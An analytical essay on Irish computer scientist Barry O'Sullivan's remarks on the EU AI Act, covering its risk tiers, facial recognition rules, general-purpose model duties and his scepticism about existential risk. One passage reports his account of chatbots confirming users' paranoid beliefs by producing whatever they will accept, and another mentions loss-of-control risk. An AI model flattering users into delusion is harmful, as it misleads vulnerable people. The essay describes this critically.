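# Barry O'Sullivan on the EU AI Act

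## O'Sullivan, the AI Act and the record of his remarks

Barry O'Sullivan is a professor of computer science at University College Cork in Ireland. From 2018 to 2020 he was vice-chair of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a 52-member panel that the European Commission set up to advise it on AI ethics and regulation. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a general law on AI. That law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others, but does not restrict most.

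O'Sullivan commented on the Act while the EU was still negotiating it, first to the press and later to members of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas. He had worked on the ideas behind the law but had no vote on its text. He said little about it, usually in answer to a question, so the date and audience of each remark matter.

### His roles and his stake in the law

Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, credits O'Sullivan with significant contributions to constraint programming. In this branch of AI, the programmer states conditions (for example, that no nurse works two night shifts in a row) and the computer searches for a solution that meets them all. The Act hardly applies to such work when it stays in the university, because it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The 2021 draft listed "search and optimization methods" among the techniques that counted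 as AI, which describes O'Sullivan's field fairly well, but the final text has no such list.

O'Sullivan's largest stake in the Act comes from the expert group. The European Commission's *Barry O'Sullivan*, a short biography, dates his appointment as vice-chair to July 2018. The group later wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". O'Sullivan told an Oireachtas committee in February 2024 that the Act "builds strongly" on the group's work, according to the official transcript, *Protection of Children in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Oireachtas, 2024). If that is right, his praise for the Act is partly praise for something he helped to make. The claim that the group "formulated" the EU's ethical approach to AI appears in nearly the same words in his testimony, in the Government of Ireland's *Barry O'Sullivan* and in a biography from IHREC, the Irish Human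 Rights and Equality Commission. All three are probably repeating one statement, in which case they count as a single piece of evidence for the group's influence.

By February 2024 O'Sullivan also represented the EU at the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum where governments and experts work on AI policy. He was therefore assessing an EU law for Irish politicians while representing the EU at the forum. His biographies don't say when this role began, so he may not have held it when he made his 2021 remarks.

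The same caution applies to his seat on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, which the government set up at the start of 2024. In an interview from that time, which appears in eolas Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the minister said the 14-member council would be independent and would "hold the feet of any government to the fire". Ireland has to enforce the Act on its own territory, so when O'Sullivan asked for better enforcement in February 2024, he was criticising the state whose government he had just begun to advise.

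His university has smaller interests in the law. University College Cork has run a training course on the Act, for which participants praise O'Sullivan by name. Its AI academy presents its teaching as a way for organisations to meet a duty under the Act. Article 4, as the EU adopted it, requires providers and deployers of AI to see that their staff understand the technology. Insight, the research centre whose Cork site he founded, is listed as a respondent in the Department of Enterprise's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

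Most of these interests would incline him to think well of the Act, or at least to want people to take it seriously, so his criticisms of it deserve somewhat more weight than his praise.

### What the Act regulates

The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. Face-matching software that is lawful for unlocking a phone can be unlawful for scanning a crowd. Officials usually explain the scheme as a pyramid with four tiers.

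Prohibited practices are at the top. Article 5 bans them, with narrow exceptions for some. The usual example is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour over time and then treating them worse in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. The draft banned this only for public authorities, as The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported in April 2021. The final ban also covers companies.

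High-risk systems are the tier below these. A provider may put one on the EU market only after meeting requirements such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system is high-risk either because its use is on a list, which includes recruitment (such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs), credit scoring and parts of policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected in 2021 that the requirements were "mainly based on self-assessment", but the final law kept this approach.

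The third tier consists of transparency duties. A company that puts a chatbot on its website must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and similar duties apply to deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that pass for real. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones. Everything else, such as spam filters, is minimal risk, a category that has no article of its own because the Act imposes almost no duties on it.

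So do most of the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, which fall mainly under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. This matters for O'Sullivan's record because recommender systems took up much of the February 2024 hearing.

The EU gave general-purpose AI models a separate set of rules outside the pyramid because nobody can say in advance what such a model will be used for. The Act defines these models as ones that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT are an obvious example. AmCham Ireland's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal on Rules Governing Artificial Intelligence* reported that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, described the rules as a two-tier approach when negotiators agreed on them in December 2023.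 The law firm Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act* lists the basic duties as technical documentation, compliance with copyright law and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic" risk, must also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The final text presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

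Both sets of rules apply when, for example, a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's language model and sells it to a bank. The model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models. The software firm, as the provider of a high-risk system, must meet that tier's requirements. The bank is a deployer, with lighter duties such as assigning competent staff to oversee the tool.

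### From proposal to law

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a first set of provisions on general-purpose AI in the position it agreed on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with a stricter version that included duties for what it called foundation models. Eight days later, the Irish government was still examining Parliament's text, according to a ministerial reply (Oireachtas, 2023).

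Negotiators for the two institutions reached a political deal on 9 December 2023. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, called it potentially the world's most influential set of AI rules. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Technology and Innovation* noted at the time that technical work on the details of the text would continue for weeks. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, by an overwhelming majority according to Caden's *Pressure is on Ireland to appoint AI regulator*, and the Council gave final consent in May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Its duties take effect in phases over 48 months, according to the Department of Enterprise's *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*.

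The EU has since changed the law again. McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* describes amendments that postponed some duties and banned tools for generating non-consensual sexual images, with compliance due by 2 December 2026.

"The AI Act" therefore refers to different texts at different dates, and some of the changes were substantial. In 2021 The National correctly gave systems that check travel documents as an example of high-risk AI under the draft, but the final text expressly excludes the verification of travel documents from its high-risk list for border control. The proposal O'Sullivan welcomed in 2021 had no rules for large language models, so his comments then are not evidence of what he thought of the rules added later.

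### When he spoke about the Act

There are four main occasions, and a fifth on which he mentioned the Act in passing.

| Date | Audience | Subject | Stage of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Readers of The National | The Commission's proposal | First draft, just published |
| 17 September 2023 | Readers of BreakingNews.ie, an Irish news site | Hype and fear about AI | Parliament and Council negotiating |
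| 13 February 2024 | Oireachtas committee on children | Protecting children from harmful uses of AI | Deal reached, Parliament's final vote a month away |
| September 2024 | Readers of Newsweek | An international convention on AI | In force for about a month |
| 21 April 2026 | Oireachtas committee on AI | AI policy, including military AI | In force for 20 months |

Only the first of these was an interview about the Act itself, and The National quotes just seven full sentences from him. In them he welcomes the plan in general terms without discussing any particular article.

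The second is weaker evidence than it appears. In *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor*, the reporter, Fox, says in a background paragraph that the expert group's work informed the Act. O'Sullivan's quoted words are about police use of facial recognition and the need for "proper legislation", and never name the Act. The interview also appears more than once in searches, and University College Cork's *Media coverage*, which supplies the date, lists it under three outlets on the same day.

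The Oireachtas transcript of the February 2024 hearing is the fullest source. Five other witnesses appeared with O'Sullivan, and most of the questions were about social media, age checks and the sexual abuse of children. He gave the Act three sentences in his opening statement and named it in three of his answers, twice on the labelling of deepfakes and once on enforcement. He also worried that regulation could leave Europe as a user of imported technology, but he did not link this concern to the Act. He told the committee that the EU had "finalised" the Act, while another witness, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, more accurately called it "nearly complete".

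In September 2024, O'Sullivan told Newsweek that the international AI convention was "weaker than the EU AI Act" (Insight Centre, *Prof Barry O'Sullivan talks to Newsweek about international AI Convention*, 2024).

The remarks of April 2026 are more substantial, but there is some doubt about who made them. VideoParlament, a website that posts recordings and unofficial transcripts of parliamentary debates, files them under the name of a deputy, Darren O'Rourke, and the transcript does not identify the speaker. The site's page on military AI from the same committee, VideoParlament's *Military AI must never decide life or death* (2026), credits another deputy with points about "Track 2 diplomacy", meaning informal talks between people who are not acting as officials. O'Sullivan does Track 2 work on military AI. The speaker on the Act also cites medical devices as something regulators already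 know how to handle, and O'Sullivan has chaired Ireland's research ethics committee for medical devices. The Irish Examiner's *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says* confirms that O'Sullivan was due to testify to the AI committee. I think the site attributes witnesses' answers to the deputies who questioned them, and that the remarks are very probably his.

Around the same time, O'Sullivan gave many more interviews in which he talked about AI but did not mention the Act. In mid-2023 he told Silicon Republic that talk of human extinction was a distraction from bias and unaccountable decisions. That October he discussed the limits of chatbots and complained that their makers were not publishing "fundamental rights assessments" (Walsh, 2023, *Thinking about thinking machines*). This comes close to the Act's subject matter, since Parliament was then pressing for such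 assessments, though from the users of high-risk systems rather than the makers of chatbots. In November he told radio listeners to "relax" (Wilson, 2023, *'Relax': People's worst fears about AI are 'not going to happen'*). A few other items might include a comment on the Act, though their titles suggest more general discussion: an RTÉ feature of 6 March 2023, a Sunday Independent article of 30 April 2023 and a radio conversation broadcast on 20 November 2023, Newstalk's *Are concerns about artificial intelligence just plain old scaremongering?* (2023).

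The most serious gap in the record is from December 2023, when the political deal on the Act settled the rules for general-purpose models. No comment by O'Sullivan on the deal has come to light, although he was giving interviews within weeks of it. His silence is not evidence that he approved of the rules. He did not discuss them at the February 2024 hearing either, so the only real indication of his view of them is the transcript from April 2026.

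## From the expert group's guidelines to a risk-based law

In February 2024 O'Sullivan told the Oireachtas committee on children that the expert group had "proposed a risk-based approach to the regulation of AI". The group's documents confirm this. His other claim, that the Act "builds strongly" on the group's work, is accurate for high-risk systems but somewhat overstated for the rest of the law.

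### The proposal for a risk-based approach

The group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, were voluntary. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a post from the time on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, found no clear support in them for new rules. Two months later, the group called for regulation in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, which addressed 33 recommendations to EU institutions and member states.

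O'Sullivan described the group's proposal accurately. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, quote the document's call for "a risk-based approach to AI policy-making" that would weigh "both individual and societal risks". The group wanted a precautionary approach to uses with "unacceptable" risks, which lets a regulator act before anyone has proved the harm. Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, a summary for an Irish think tank, reported that the group wanted "risk classes", with a response proportionate to each.

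The proposal's influence is harder to judge. A few weeks after it appeared, Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become Commission president, promised legislation on AI. Smuha coordinated the expert group's work at the Commission, yet she and Yeung write that nobody will ever know whether the Recommendations prompted the promise. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 then sorted AI into two categories, high-risk and everything else, and did not follow the advice on unacceptable harm. That category returned in the 2021 proposal. By then Germany's Data Ethics Commission had published a five-level risk pyramid, which resembles the Act's scheme more closely than anything in the White Paper.

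The Act also differs from what the group had in mind. The software industry's trade association, BSA (2019), praised the group for recommending a "risk-based and sectoral approach", but the Act is a single law for nearly all sectors. The group's "societal risks" are also mostly absent from the Act, whose high-risk rules address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

O'Sullivan has given the main reason for the risk-based approach several times, though he has not defended it at length. In 2021 he told The National that AI technologies were "potentially harmful if used incorrectly", and that regulation was appropriate "for those cases where issues arise". In February 2024 he told the committee that the technology was "not problematic per se". If the harm comes from particular uses, a law can restrict those uses and leave the rest alone. This argument works well for face matching or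 CV sorting, but less well for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI regulation should be risk-based but that important provisions of the Act depart from this approach, though he thinks the law contains the tools to correct them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. Legislators assigned uses to tiers partly through political bargaining. O'Sullivan's argument supports having tiers, but it can't show that the EU put the right uses in them.

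### The seven requirements in the final Act

The table shows where the main parts of the seven requirements in the 2019 Guidelines ended up.

| Requirement in 2019 | Main place in the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 27 | Oversight binding for high-risk systems; rights assessments binding on some deployers |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Binding for high-risk systems |
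| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Data quality binding for high-risk systems; privacy mostly left to data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13, Article 50 | Binding for high-risk systems; lighter duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 10 and 95 | Bias checks binding for high-risk systems; diverse design teams voluntary |
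| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95 | Largely voluntary |
| Accountability | Articles 17, 73, 85 and 86 | Partly binding for high-risk systems |

The Act adopted human oversight from the Guidelines almost unchanged. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can monitor, override and stop it. The Guidelines also recommended assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't have to do one, although its software is high-risk.

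Robustness and safety became Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) and Article 9 (the risk-management system). This was the easiest of the seven to turn into engineering requirements, and it probably changed least.

The third requirement, privacy and data governance, is divided between two laws. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the quality of the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems, while privacy remains mainly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 10 also lets providers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect bias.

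The Guidelines asked for systems whose decisions people could trace and understand. Articles 11 and 12 of the Act require documentation and automatic logs, but the information required by Article 13 goes to the deployer. People affected by a decision get less. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system. O'Sullivan gave the committee reason to expect little from such rights. He called explanation "a surprisingly difficult problem" and said that explanations under the GDPR had become "quite diluted" because they are so hard to generate.

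On fairness, Article 10 obliges providers to check their data for bias and take measures against it, and Article 16 requires them to ensure accessibility for people with disabilities. The group had also asked for the participation of people affected by a system. That request is reflected in Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act also leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct. Article 95 suggests that these codes cover energy-efficient design and training, but no provider of a high-risk system has to meet an energy limit. Outside the risk tiers, most providers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their model consumed, which is the nearest the Act comes to a binding rule. Societal well-being, the other half of the requirement, is slightly better protected because the Act treats AI intended to influence elections as high-risk.

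Of the seven requirements, accountability is the most scattered across the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system and report serious incidents, and anyone may complain to a regulator. The Guidelines also included redress, but the Act creates no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding preamble, lists all seven requirements and explains all but accountability.

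For any system outside the regulated categories, the Guidelines' requirements remain voluntary, as they were in 2019. Recital 27 calls them "non-binding" and presents them as a basis for the voluntary codes. According to Smuha and Yeung, the expert group had recommended making the Guidelines mandatory for the public sector and asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments for private firms. Under the Act, a council that uses AI to plan its bin collections has no more duties than a haulage company using the same software.

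"Builds strongly" is therefore a fair description of the high-risk chapter. The Commission agreed, writing in the memorandum to its 2021 proposal that the high-risk requirements derived from the group's Guidelines. The phrase is less accurate for the Act as a whole.

### Smuha and Yeung's criticism

Smuha and Yeung object mainly to the EU putting the requirements that the Act kept into its product safety system, which it also uses for toys and lifts. This left most of the judgement to the companies.

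Exam-marking software is on the high-risk list, but a firm that sells it may decide that its product poses no significant risk, in which case the high-risk requirements don't apply (systems that profile people can't be exempted this way). Otherwise, the firm itself identifies the risks to students and judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", the term used in Article 9. The students, who bear that risk, might well judge it differently. The firm then declares that it complies and puts the product on the market. No outside body has to check this, except for certain biometric systems.

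The firm will probably follow technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Smuha and Yeung doubt that committees of engineers can write such standards for fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, but whether a system interferes unjustifiably with someone's privacy depends on the circumstances and legal argument.

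They support their case with two examples from product safety. One study found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify themselves, than in the US, which requires independent testing. This gives their case some support, though recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look. The other example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. A German certification body had approved the company and audited its paperwork, but was not required to inspect the implants. PIP is therefore a good argument for inspecting the product, but not for outside certification in itself.

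One reply is that the expert group itself asked for flexibility. Ní Cheallacháin reports that it favoured a "principle-based approach" and warned against "prescriptive regulation", and its Guidelines came with a checklist for organisations to assess themselves. Broad duties that companies interpret are therefore partly the group's own idea, although it also wanted some oversight before a system went into use. Another reply is that the word "acceptable" could be given a clearer meaning. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading it through an established test in safety law, that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that test, a firm would have to keep reducing a risk until further measures cost far more than they were worth.

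Before the Act, a company could ignore all seven requirements without breaking any AI-specific law. The Act changed that, but the objection about who decides remains. Even with a better test of "acceptable", the exam-marking firm would still apply it first, and a regulator would check only later, if at all. Smuha and Yeung expected no evidence on how well the Act works before the end of 2026, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so the evidence will come even later.

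### His welcome for the 2021 proposal

O'Sullivan's comments to The National in April 2021 were warmer than anything he has said about the Act since. He expected the proposal to have a "massive impact" and to become "a world-leading piece of legislation", but didn't explain how. The usual explanation is the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because they want access to the EU market. The Act strengthens this effect somewhat by covering foreign providers that sell into the EU, and some whose systems run abroad if people use the output in the EU.

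He also thought the law would protect citizens, businesses and democracies. The draft did so only indirectly because, as Smuha and Yeung point out, it put duties on companies but gave no rights to the people AI systems affect. The final Act added rights to complain and to an explanation, so it fits his description better than the draft he was praising.

His main argument was that nobody ten or fifteen years earlier would have imagined the impact of social media, and that the Commission was right to conclude that AI could do harm if people used it badly. This is a persuasive reason to legislate early, but an odd fit for this law, because social media's recommender systems fall largely outside it. Parliament tried in 2023 to put the largest platforms' recommender systems on the high-risk list, but the negotiators took them out.

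The reporter illustrated the ban with a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. This is the article's best-known example, but it doesn't appear in O'Sullivan's quotes. Article 5 prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't mention toys, but a doll that dares a four-year-old to climb out of a window would be illegal. A doll that nags the child to keep playing would probably be legal, unless the harm became serious.

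The 2021 draft of the ban applied only if the system exploited the vulnerability "in order to" distort behaviour, so a manufacturer could have argued that it never meant to. The final version also covers systems that merely have this effect, but the harm must now be "significant". In February 2024 O'Sullivan told the committee, without giving examples, that the Act would prohibit some specific uses involving children. He was right. Besides the ban on exploiting age, the Act bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

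### Police facial recognition

O'Sullivan made forecasts about facial recognition that are specific enough to check. He first took a position in June 2022, when Ireland's justice minister planned to give the technology to the Garda Síochána, the national police. In Maynooth University's *Ireland experts' red-line on garda facial recognition tech* (2022), he called the plan "premature" because Ireland would be subject to the coming EU rules, and added that experts knew "the risks are too significant".

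In September 2023 he told Fox that real-time use by the police looked more likely to be illegal in Europe. Police could still identify people from recordings afterwards. He objected to surveillance without people's knowledge or consent, and pointed out that most people are not criminals, so the harm to their "agency and privacy" was too great. Parliament was then asking for a ban on live use with no exceptions.

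Parliament didn't get it. Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed serious crime

A member state must first pass a law that allows such uses. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without it and request it within 24 hours. O'Sullivan was therefore right about the general rule, and the ban is complete in a country that passes no such law. Smuha and Yeung worry that the exceptions will lead governments to install the cameras anyway, and that they could then expand their use just by changing the settings.

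His forecast about recordings was correct. Using them to identify people later is high-risk but lawful. Article 26(10) requires police searching for a particular suspect to request authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts linked to the crime. They must not run searches that have no connection to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

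The reason he gave doesn't fully explain why the law should treat live and recorded identification so differently, because a recording of a crowd also shows mostly innocent people who never consented. Recital 32 gives a better reason, which is that live identification takes effect at once and leaves little chance to correct a mistake. An officer can stop the wrong man within a minute, whereas a recording leaves time to check the match first.

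A second look may not help much, because officers tend to defer to the software's match, according to the AI Advisory Council's *Advice to Government* (2024). O'Sullivan was a member of the council, which approved the paper, but he wasn't in the sub-group that prepared it. The council also used false-match rates from American government tests to examine an algorithm that the Garda had cited as 99% accurate. If 82,300 people filled Dublin's Croke Park stadium, the software would produce about 10 false matches if they were all European men aged 20 to 35, and about 584 if they were all West African women. The tests used good photographs, and the council expected worse results from street cameras.

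The council advised against buying or deploying facial recognition until independent experts had tested it in realistic conditions, and it made no exception for searches of recordings. This advice goes further than O'Sullivan's 2023 remarks, which described later identification without objecting to it. The Department of Justice replied that the technology would save thousands of hours of work and spare officers from sorting images of child abuse by hand (The Irish Times, *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance*, 2025).

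Ireland also has an exemption that his 2022 statement did not account for. Under Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, some EU rules on police and judicial cooperation don't bind Ireland. Recital 40 applies this exemption to the ban on live facial recognition and to the authorisation rule in Article 26(10), where Irish police work falls outside the EU cooperation rules that Ireland has joined. The requirements for high-risk systems still apply, as does the ban on building face databases by scraping images from the internet. O'Sullivan is not known to have commented on the exemption.

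McLaughlin (2025), in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, dates the first outline of the Irish bill to 14 December 2023, days after the political deal on the AI Act. Parliament passed the bill in July 2026, and it is now the *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026*. It takes effect only when the minister orders it.

The new law allows what it calls "biometric analysis" of recorded footage. Gardaí may search images in their possession for other appearances of the same person, without using the software to find out who that person is, according to Irish Legal News' *Garda biometric analysis bill published*. The government's first outline had used the AI Act's term, "biometric identification". According to a digest from the Oireachtas research service, the main difference between the two is the use of a database for comparison. The change could matter a good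 deal, because a system that compares faces only within a set of footage may fall outside the AI Act's definition of remote identification, and so outside the related high-risk rules. In *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*, critics told Biometric Update that the bill lacked legal clarity and could conflict with the AI Act.

The government plans a second bill, which would allow both later and live identification against a database. It has promised that the purposes of live use will comply with Article 5, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures Government approval to publish legislation*. If Ireland's exemption is as wide as Recital 40 suggests, this compliance is a political choice, and a later government could allow more, within the limits of data protection and human rights law. O'Sullivan's forecast that live use would be illegal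 in Europe is therefore least certain in his own country.

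## General-purpose models, deepfakes and the limits of the Act

Large language models are hard to place in a law that sorts AI by use, because one model can write a love letter, rank job applicants or explain how a virus spreads. In April 2026 O'Sullivan called such models a big challenge for the Act. His earlier remarks on the law's limits were mostly about deepfakes and social media.

### Models without an intended purpose

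The Act's tiers depend largely on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) described the rise of models that have no such purpose. In the subtitle, they compare trying to regulate these models to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

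Under the 2021 draft, a developer that advertised no high-risk use would have had no high-risk duties, even if hundreds of its customers used the model to screen job applicants. The duties would have fallen on those customers, who would have lacked the information about training and testing that they needed to carry them out. Putting every general-purpose model in the high-risk tier would have been too strict, because a model used mostly for recipes would have needed the same checks.

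ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The legislators argued about foundation models almost to the end of the negotiations, and a note from the Council of the European Union (2023) lists the topic among those still open before the fifth round of talks. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

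O'Sullivan seems to have said nothing publicly about this dispute or the deal that ended it. In November 2023, he wrote in RTÉ's *AI 2023* that "some believe" general-purpose AI to be "on the horizon", and that existing systems tended to do one task well. He was describing as a future technology something the negotiators were already trying to regulate. He wasn't quite consistent, because a month earlier he had told Walsh that some systems could do more than "just one thing".

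### The rules in Articles 51 to 55

The December 2023 compromise set minimum standards for all foundation models, as Hacker (2023) noted in a statement on the deal. The final Act renames them general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63), as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes. The Act attaches duties to the model itself, whatever people use it for. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* discusses whether this departs from the original risk-based approach. The basic duties do depart from it, because Article 53 applies both to a model that writes recipes and to one that could write malware.

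Article 53 also requires the developer to give firms that build on its model, such as those that screen job applicants, enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Developers that release a model openly, for anyone to download and modify, don't have this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act applies its risk-based approach to general-purpose models through the category of systemic risk. Article 51 ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic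 risk, or change the threshold.

Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protection against theft.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Fine-tuners are harder to classify because they train a finished model further and can become providers themselves. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, this normally happens only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Most firms that adapt a large model will use far less.

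The articles are brief, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model. Most large Western developers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

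Gstrein and colleagues thought the success of these rules would depend on enforcement. The Commission enforces them for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### His view in April 2026

As far as O'Sullivan has given an opinion of these rules, he gave it to the Oireachtas committee on AI on 21 April 2026. The only known transcript, in VideoParliament's *Darren O'Rourke Urges Ireland to Tighten AI Risk Rules* (2026), is automatic, but the deputy turns to "Professor O'Sullivan" by name just before the answer, so the speaker is very likely O'Sullivan. The exact words are less certain, since the software transcribed "Oireachtas" as "Iraqis" on another page from the same hearing.

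O'Sullivan thought that the Act "gets us some of the way there". He saw its big challenge as things that are "not well classified", such as large language models and general-purpose AI systems, which he called "potentially really harmful". He contrasted them with medical devices.

The Act does classify general-purpose models, as those with systemic risk and those without, so the criticism is wrong if taken literally. It is fairer as a criticism of how the Act classifies them. A regulator knows what a pacemaker is for and can test whether it works. The number of operations in a training run measures the computing used, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do and a worse one to what people will do with it. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing can stay below the threshold, at least until the Commission designates the model as having systemic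 risk.

Another witness at the hearing also complained about classification, but wanted smart home devices and video games moved into the high-risk tier. The EU could do that by adding them to a list, but no addition would solve O'Sullivan's problem, because a language model has no single use to list.

He added that those who would do most harm with AI "don't care one bit about the law", and mentioned terrorism and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). This is true, but Article 55 doesn't depend on terrorists obeying it, because it requires the developer to find out whether its model would help someone make a weapon and to reduce that risk before a terrorist uses the model. The approach works worst for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back.

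His other example was people who develop delusions while talking to chatbots. O'Sullivan explained how this might happen in *ChatGPT is not your friend*, an Irish Examiner article probably from 2025. A chatbot doesn't understand whether its text is true and produces what the user is likely to accept, so a person with paranoid beliefs can steer the conversation until the chatbot confirms them. He compared ChatGPT to Dan, a barfly in an Irish television comedy who answers any question earnestly and makes up a few details. He also noted that there was no clinical literature on "AI psychosis" yet.

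The Act deals with this harm only indirectly. The duty to tell users that a chatbot is a machine is little help to someone who knows this and still believes what it says. The Code's rule on manipulation mainly covers influence over large populations or important decision-makers. But a signatory must report within ten days if it learns that a model with systemic risk was probably involved in someone's death.

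O'Sullivan proposed education as part of the remedy and cited the Act's duty on AI literacy. That duty never covered the chatbot's ordinary users, and the EU has since weakened it. Companies now have to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

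### Existential risk and the off switch

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In response, O'Sullivan complained to Silicon Republic about distraction and called the extinction narrative "at best, irresponsible".

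That September he told Fox that it was "totally nuts" to say the technology threatened human existence, and that developers who really believed it would try to turn their systems off. He suspected that some developers just didn't want to be on "the wrong side of history". For him, the important questions were how to operate AI properly and how to get "proper legislation in place". In October he asked Walsh why AI was available to the public if it was an existential threat.

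In February 2024, he applied the same test to lobbying. According to the Oireachtas transcript, he found it "regrettable" that the big AI companies had asked the US Congress to regulate them. He argued that they didn't believe what they were saying, since they "did not go home and turn off their AI systems" but upgraded them and built more.

The argument assumes that a company can make the world safer by stopping. Suppose two companies both fear that the next generation of models could be catastrophic. If one stops, the other carries on, the danger hardly changes, and the company that stopped loses its customers and any influence over what happens next. Both may therefore continue while wishing for something that would stop them together, most obviously a law. Since a frightened company and a cynical one might both ask Congress for regulation and then build a bigger model, O'Sullivan can't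 use that behaviour to tell them apart.

It also does not apply to people who have no AI system to switch off, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. One of his worries was an arms race between technology companies.

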